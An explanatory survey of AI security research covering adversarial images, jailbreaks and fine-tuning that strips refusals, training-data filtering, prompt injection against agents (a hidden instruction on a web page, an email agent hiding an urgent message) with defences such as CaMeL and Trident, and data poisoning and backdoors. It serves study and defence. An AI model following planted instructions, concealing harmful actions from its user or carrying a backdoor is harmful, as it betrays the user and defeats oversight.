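Most altered images come from ordinary causes, such as camera blur or snow, rather than attacks. A drawing of a fox also has different colours and textures from a photograph of one. Earlier networks often failed on such images, and broad pretraining has helped with them, as Bommasani and colleagues expected.

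The most useful comparison is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Despite the title, they did not compute tiny changes from a model's gradients. They used visible ones, such as blur and other corruptions, artistic renditions, pasted objects and semi-transparent geometric masks, and counted how often a picture that a model had labelled correctly then got a wrong label. Across the models, the error rate in percent followed

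$$\text{error} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

By this line, a model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images would fail on about 36% of the altered pictures, and one trained on ten thousand times as many would fail on about 24%. Some of that improvement is due to model size, because the models trained on larger datasets were usually larger too. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the failure rate.

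The quality of the data mattered too. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10% of the pictures after training on a curated dataset less than a hundredth the size of some others. CLIP models mostly did worse than the quantity of their data would predict, presumably because their captioned web images were of lower quality. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) also found CLIP models unusually weak against random noise. It traced much of this weakness to the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network, and found that changing them helped.

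The risk per picture from natural changes has therefore shrunk, though people still recognise altered pictures better than the models do. In a small test by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people recognised more than 93% of masked pictures at every level of difficulty, while most of the models tested got much worse even with light masks.

A network can handle natural variation such as snow and sketches well and still fail when an attacker computes the worst possible change of 8/255, so gains on natural variation shouldn't be counted as progress against attackers. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions hardened against attack and found that, in most cases, the hardened versions did worse on natural variation.

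### What hardening can and can't do

The main defence against small deliberate changes is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier, and the error rate under their attack fell from 89% to 18%. (When the hardened network was wrong, it was still 81% confident on average.)

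This defence works better at larger scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves to results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories, to predict how accuracy under attack grows with more computing power and data. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. People also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer show what their label says. The study concludes that reaching that level requires better methods, not only larger models. These results are for networks trained specifically to resist attack, on pictures much simpler than the ones people send to a chatbot. Making language models larger doesn't consistently make them more resistant to attack.

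A shared encoder can make defence easier for new products but harder for existing ones. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pretraining, and multimodal models built on the hardened encoder also became more robust. One repair can therefore spread as one fault does, but only to products built on the new encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) discusses an existing product, PaliGemma, a multimodal model whose developers kept the image encoder fixed. Adversarial training of that encoder would mean retraining the whole model. With a single-task classifier, an engineer could retrain just the network that had the problem.

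The risk from deliberate attacks has grown. Attackers with a model's weights could already succeed nearly every time in 2013, but attackers without them can now practise on dozens of public encoders, and a single pattern can disrupt several tasks and products. Errors also do more harm when the model moderates pictures or works as an agent, and an old encoder inside a large model is expensive to replace. These experiments measure how easily models fail when researchers attack them, not how often anyone else attacks them. Image moderation is a likely target for real attacks, because people who want to post forbidden pictures already have a reason to try.

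## Prompts and fine-tuning that undo trained refusals

An ImageNet classifier contains nothing its developers would want to keep from the public, and someone who fools it gets only a wrong label for a picture. A foundation model learns chemistry, medicine and programming from the web, including information its developers don't want it to give out, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. The developers therefore train it afterwards to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer them anyway.

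Trained refusals can be undone because a model acquires its knowledge first, and refusal training then changes what it does with that knowledge but removes little of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of abilities the model already has. Those abilities remain intact, so a prompt or further fine-tuning that gets past the wrapper makes them available again.

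Jailbreaks are therefore a new risk in terms of their mechanism. Like adversarial examples, they come from searching for an input that makes a network misbehave, but the search is much less constrained. For altered images, a bound such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel defines exactly which inputs the network has to handle. A jailbreak does not have to be disguised, because the person who writes the prompt also wants the answer. It can have any wording or length, and there is no obvious way to define the full set of prompts that ask for the same forbidden thing.

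An attack's success is also harder to measure. A program can check whether a label is wrong, but deciding whether an answer gives real help with a weapon requires judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. An answer can sound dangerous but be useless. If it is useful, the attacker can use it elsewhere.

### Larger models are not reliably harder to attack

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing leading models for the British government, Davies recalls a hope that smarter models would understand the situation well enough that nobody could get them to say harmful things. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are more robust, using models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, that ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights).

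Six of the seven tasks were classification. In four of them, models decided whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, whether two passwords matched, or whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second. The other two used people's comparisons of chatbot answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Classification was useful for studying jailbreaks because wrong labels are unambiguous and even tiny models can do most of these tasks, which allowed the team to compare model sizes across three orders of magnitude. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 models received harmful questions and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered.

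The team then ran automated attacks of different strengths. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that a model got wrong after the attack, counting only those it had handled correctly before. On film reviews, the rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and below 20% against the largest. Size made no visible difference on word length, and on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed. Size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

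Only the task with harmful questions showed a steady benefit from model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which these models had already received and which seems to work better on larger models. They tested that idea with adversarial training, the same defence developers use for images. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

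Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance. They still used more computing power, because each round takes more with a larger model. Their resistance also carried over better to a moderately changed attack, though no model reliably withstood a more heavily changed one.

To see which side gains as both spend more, the team compared two quantities on the spam task. One is $D$, the computing power that the defender spends on adversarial training. The other is $A$, the computing power that an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Roughly,

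$$A \propto D^{\,s} \quad \text{with } s < 1$$

for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5 (an invented value), a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every size tested. But the whole curve moved in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model might eventually cost more to attack than to defend.

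That is a long extrapolation from spam filtering with models of at most 12 billion parameters. The set-up may also make the defender look stronger than it is, because the main attack program worked on each input separately and had to repeat its search for every email. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests only has to search once. Other defences have also performed poorly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks or planted instructions, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

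### Where the progress came from

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a similar pattern in commercial models. It compared their scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. Differences in scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The amount of work a company had put into its safeguards mattered more.

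Some models have become harder to jailbreak as companies have added filters that check conversations as they happen and put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks themselves. The institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known method for one model, but spent more than seven hours developing a new method for another released six months later. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it got were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

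The protection also varies by type of request. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. This helps explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people post screenshots of its model's failures.

Differences between companies are larger still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5 the cost was $58 across all the fields tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated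 that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The toolkit doesn't contain every known attack, and skilled people can find more than it does, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting the cost of an attack. For an attacker who just wants an answer from some capable model, only the lowest figure matters. If the best-protected model refuses, that person may switch to another company's model, although each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice them.

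### One attempt and fifty attempts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models, partly by running public contests with prizes for getting past safeguards. It uses attacks from these contests in its own tests, so its results show what practised attackers can do rather than what a beginner could.

As of December 2026, the tracker lists the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models. An attempt is a jailbreak attack, in one or more messages, aimed at getting help with chemical or biological weapons. This rate does not measure the share of harmful requests that a patient attacker could eventually get answered, or the share of attackers who succeed.

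*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the formula that connects one attempt with many. If every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

because the attacker fails overall only by failing $K$ times in a row. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, $p$ is 1.4%, so fifty attempts give $1 - 0.986^{50}$, or about 51%. For Gemini 4 Neon, $p$ is 5.7% and the result is $1 - 0.943^{50}$, or about 95%. The table applies the formula to three models from November 2026.

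| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail the chemical test on a single attempt, but less than twice as likely to fail at least once in fifty attempts. The better safeguards mostly delay an attacker, who would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 with Gemini 4 Neon.

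These results depend heavily on the attempts being independent, which they may not be, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose that 90% of requests never succeed and that each attempt on the other 10% succeeds 14% of the time, so the average is still 1.4% per attempt. After fifty attempts on each request, almost all of the easier ones have succeeded, but they make up only about 10% of all requests, compared with the 51% expected under independence.

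*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance that an attempt succeeds as an unknown quantity $\theta$ that varies, rather than a fixed number. The probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then the average of $1-(1-\theta)^K$ over the possible values of $\theta$. For a given average $\theta$, this variation can only lower that probability.

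Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In one set of contest results on Gray Swan's tracker, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had had a 2.8% chance, about a quarter of the people would have succeeded within eleven messages. The average person sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up early, but success seems to have been concentrated among people who found something that worked and kept using it.

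The simple formula can also give too low an estimate because attackers learn. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, and someone with a universal jailbreak is unlikely to need fifty attempts at a new request.

Account bans change the calculation by limiting how long an attacker can continue. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability $d$ that the company bans the account. The chance of a success before the ban is

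$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With an invented $d$ of 5%, this gives 22% for $p = 1.4\%$ and 55% for $p = 5.7\%$, however many times the attacker tries. Without bans, both would approach 100% as attempts increase. Low success rates per attempt and account monitoring therefore work well together, because a model that refuses more often gives the company more chances to notice the attacker. But if the attacker can open two more accounts, the 22% becomes 53%, so the effectiveness of bans depends on how well the company can keep banned users from returning.

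Comparing published rates takes some care because results can depend on how and when a model was tested. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' refusal scores can change from one day to the next as companies adjust their safeguards, so a rate measured in November may not hold for the same model in January.

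### Safeguards on a downloaded model

A company that runs its own model can filter conversations, ban accounts, and fix a jailbreak after somebody reports it. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer, and it can't recall the copies to fix a weakness. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the filters and try as many jailbreaks as they like. They can also skip jailbreaks and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as cheap and technically basic.

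Anyone could download and fine-tune earlier networks too, but fine-tuning an image classifier only produced a different image classifier. A small amount of training can restore access to dangerous knowledge that a foundation model learned in pretraining. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, compares open models with and without their safeguards and finds that the difference often grows with model size, since larger models can provide more dangerous information once they stop refusing.

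Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, people could consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights), and often fewer. The team also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a business that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

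The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on closed models cannot keep people from getting an ability for long. The UK AI Security Institute argues that these safeguards are still worth having because a delay gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Developers could also keep dangerous material out of pretraining, so that a jailbreak or fine-tuning has little to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. First, a program searched each document for technical terms on a list. About 92% of the documents passed, and a small classifier examined the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged.

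The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what a weapon would require. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version of the test that doesn't show the choices together.

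Filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about these topics, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not weaken them.

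O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who can run it for that long can probably run it for longer. They think the main obstacle may be finding suitable text. The harmless dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset of dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

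Deleting whole documents also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so a news story could stay in the training data without its sentence about a disease. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

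After tokens were removed from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology results suffered slightly, and their results in subjects far from medicine were unaffected. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

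Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, models trained on data with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They suggest that a model can easily learn to separate a subject it has seen from one it hasn't. However, the filtered models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so developers could not easily teach them to refuse questions about infectious diseases while answering questions about neurology.

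Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. Anyone who can find such a passage could also read it, which limits the added risk, though a model might explain it or combine it with other sources. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

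It is also unclear how well these results apply to leading models, which are far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool. Several leading developers say they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained in detail what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

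Some harmful abilities may be impossible to filter out. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as a recipe for a pathogen. The ability to write a convincing scam email isn't confined to a few documents, because it draws on the same ordinary prose that makes a model useful for writing any other email.

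## Instructions hidden in the data a model reads

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads while doing an ordinary task for the user. This is unlike a jailbreak, where the user is trying to get a forbidden answer.

Suppose somebody asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page's owner has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system that reads the page to recommend a particular brand of flour. The assistant's software fetches the page and places its text after the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model receives all three as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. The sentence about flour is a request in plain English, just like the user's, so the model may act on it. If it does, the user gets a reasonable summary that ends by praising the flour, and cannot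 see why.

Developers mark fetched text as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. But the marks are tokens too, and no separate software enforces them, so the protection depends on how well the model has learned to take them into account.

When the term "prompt injection" came into use in 2022, people mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, typing something to override the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that the attacker could be someone else. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and they found that text on the page could steer it even when the user couldn't see the text. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's code, and pointed out that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on language models. An attacker can write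 the instructions in ordinary language, whereas altering an image to fool a classifier usually takes gradients and a substitute network.

Earlier neural networks, such as the spam filters of 2015, also read text from strangers. Spammers could word an email to get past the filter, but the worst result was an email in the wrong folder. If a language model sorts the same inbox, a sender can give it a different task by writing instructions in an email. Computer security has long dealt with programs that confuse data with instructions, but the problem is new for neural networks.

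### The fix that worked for databases

The best-known version of that problem is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types characters that end the form value and start a new command, the database runs the visitor's command.

Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value for the blank, so nothing in it can become a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published his *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

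He argues that models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't handle commands and values separately. He prefers to compare a model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He also warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

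This argument is about guarantees and does not establish how often attacks succeed. A model might resist nearly every planted instruction even though nobody can predict which ones it will follow.

### From a bad summary to a sent email

The harm a planted sentence can do depends mostly on the tools connected to the model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that the software around an agent runs the model's tool calls without notifying the user, and that a developer can make the agent more capable just by giving it more tools.

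Giving a model a new tool also gives an attacker something to use. A chatbot with no tools can only give the user a bad answer, such as the advertisement for flour. An assistant that can read and send email may follow an instruction in one message and forward the user's other emails to a stranger. An agent that operates the user's browser can act as though the user were at the keyboard. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as they could with direct access to the same tools.

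Greshake and colleagues predicted much of this in 2023. They described assistants that would spread planted text like a computer worm, reading it in one email and copying it into the next, and attacks that would persist across conversations because the application had saved the planted text in its memory.

The user may not notice that an assistant has followed a planted instruction. In one test scenario from a public competition in 2025, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains a planted instruction. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and summarizes only the other emails, so the user misses the deadline.

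### How often the attacks work

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used data from that competition, run by Gray Swan, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools such as email, worked on code, or operated a computer through screenshots. Participants wrote text to be inserted at one fixed place in the material the agent would read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

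The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for agents with tools, 3.1% for agents operating a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. Models' scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to their resistance to these attacks, which fits the results on jailbreaks. Participants eventually succeeded in all 37 scored scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 with Claude Opus 4.5.

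Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But a rate per attempt also counts the failures while an attacker is still practising. When the team reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

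If an attacker sent the same planted email to 10,000 people (an invented number) whose assistants run on the same model, the attack would work on 50 of them at a 0.5% success rate and on 5,000 at 50%. The true figure would probably be well below 5,000, because inboxes differ more than reruns of a single scenario do. Even so, the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a practised attacker could achieve.

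The team turned the competition into a benchmark of 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, and tried every attack on the other models too. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 2.5% of them, and Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, followed 53%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed 16%, down from 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked most often on other models, with success rates of 44% to 81% depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the shared weakness probably comes from how developers train models to follow instructions in general.

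Models released since then have mostly improved. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

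OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show that it is harder to protect a model from instructions that arrive through a tool than from those a user types. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override its instructions. It failed on 3.77% of attacks that came through a tool, about 75 times the rate. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

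Small models with added defences did far worse in November 2026. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made 360 web pages, each with a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice but had a button leading to the attacker. Half the pages were for agents that see only screenshots, and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence stopped it. The attacker could use feedback from the defence to revise each pop-up over up to ten rounds.

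The average success rate was about 92% for both kinds of agent, across ten defences for one and eleven for the other. Adapting the attack hardly mattered against most of these defences. With no defence, the original pop-ups succeeded 89% of the time on one kind of agent and 92% on the other, and most defences barely changed this. Three of them only added warnings to the agent's prompt, and the success rate was slightly higher with the warnings than without. SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for signs of injected content, was an exception. It cut the rate to 16% for agents with the list of buttons, but the attacker then adapted and raised it to 81%.

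Both kinds of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, so the 92% doesn't contradict the 0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. But a business that builds an agent on a cheap open model has good reason to worry about the 92%. The pop-ups also worked, unchanged, on models with 12 and 30 billion parameters.

Zhang's team then trained one of the detectors on their own attack pages. This stopped all the attacks, but the detector flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. Legitimate websites also ask people to sign in and accept notifications, so such a request is weak evidence of an attack.

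### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Since no training or filter reliably keeps a model from following planted instructions, some researchers design the surrounding system so that following them does little damage. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes heuristics, such as marking untrusted text, from architectures that keep the text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the principle behind such architectures in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

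In their simplest example, a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before reading anything else, the assistant commits to two actions, reading today's calendar and then emailing the boss. A planted sentence in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's text, so the boss may receive nonsense or something harmful.

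A stricter design uses a planning model, which controls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model, which reads that text but has no tools. If the second model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the planning model can pass the label to the email tool without seeing the address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, extends this design by having the planning model write a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted data is read. As the program runs, the system checks where each piece of data is going.

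*Trident* (2026), which presents a newer design, measured how this protection affects the number of tasks a system completes. It tested several systems on AgentDojo, an established set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks, and on ReplanInject, its own set of 45 tasks. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, completed without an attack, and the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded. FIDES is another design that hides untrusted text from the planner.

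| System | AgentDojo tasks completed | ReplanInject tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | ReplanInject attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | about 86% | 34.1% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trident, every request approved | 68.0% | 60.7% | 0.1% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent. On ReplanInject it completed very few, because in nearly all of those tasks part of the plan depends on what the untrusted text says. For example, an assistant told to deal with a caterer's email can't plan its actions until it reads whether the caterer wants payment, a guest list or both. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, its rules blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, because the action depended on untrusted data.

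These figures come from a rival team, which built ReplanInject around tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. The AgentDojo result is harder to dismiss. CaMeL lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate there from 87% to 46%, although the unprotected model had already resisted every attack in that test. On ReplanInject, attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 13% of the time, so resisting every AgentDojo attack didn't prove it was safe.

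Trident lets the planner learn a little from the untrusted text. A second model reads the text and answers the planner's questions on a fixed form. The planner sees an answer only if the form allows a limited set of values, such as yes or no, and everything else stays sealed. A third model writes the rules for permitted actions without seeing any untrusted text, and ordinary software checks every action against them. That software also counts how much information gets through. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit, and a choice among eight options costs three. If $\beta$ is the limit in bits on answers and $\sigma$ is the limit on other signals, such as error messages, then for a given task the attacker can choose among at most

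$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

courses of action. With limits of three bits and two bits, for example, this is 32. The team proved the bound and checked the proof by computer.

The bound was loose in practice. The typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits on answers alone, which would allow more than 500,000 courses of action. The team ran its main tests without limiting the bits and attributes the results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's approval of doubtful actions.

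The results depend a good deal on what the user approves. The table's 4.1% is for a user who approves everything, and no attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the team assumed a user who rejected every request showing the attacker's action. Real users fall between the two, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions. Trident with GPT-4.1 asked for approval about once per attacked run, and roughly one request in eleven showed the attacker's action. A version of FIDES that also asks for approval completed 75% of attacked tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than Trident's 64%, but it asked more often.

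The three hardest tasks for Trident were ones in which the user only told the agent where to look, with a request like "do what this email says". If the user approved everything, attacks on these tasks succeeded 14% to 28% of the time, depending on the model. The user has asked the agent to take instructions from the email, so no rule can always separate the user's wishes from the attacker's. For such cases, David C relays a suggestion from an online discussion between two developers that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing that person's text. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could, which is safe but rules out much of what people want an email agent to do.

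## Poisoned training data

An instruction planted on a web page affects a model only while the model is reading the page. If a developer collects the page as training data, the text can change the model's weights, and the effect remains after the page is gone. This is called data poisoning. Researchers have mostly studied it through backdoors, learned behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

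### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in image classifiers. One of their networks sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To poison its training set, they copied some of the pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label. The trained network classified 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a customer who tested it would hardly have noticed the difference. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

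The attacker in this scenario trained the network for a customer or uploaded it for others to download, and controlled both the labels and the training run. An outsider had a much harder job, since a picture planted in a dataset like ImageNet had to get past the workers who checked the labels.

### Datasets that anyone can write to

Collecting training data from the web made poisoning easier for outsiders. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses with captions or labels. Users download the images themselves, and the images may have changed since the datasets' makers looked at them. Anyone who buys an expired web domain on the list can replace its images. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M dataset, or about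 40,000. Researchers had already planted backdoors in earlier experiments by poisoning shares that small.

Attackers can poison training data through Wikipedia by timing their edits. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy.

The maintainers of six of the ten datasets then adopted a check that compares each download with a digital fingerprint of the original. This check doesn't protect against pages that were already malicious when the maintainers first collected them. At the time, Carlini's team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

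### 250 documents

Researchers used to express how much poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for instance, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly assumed an attacker who controls 0.1%. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens of planted text. If the required percentage stayed constant, large models would be harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more data and the attacker would have to plant proportionally more.

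Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

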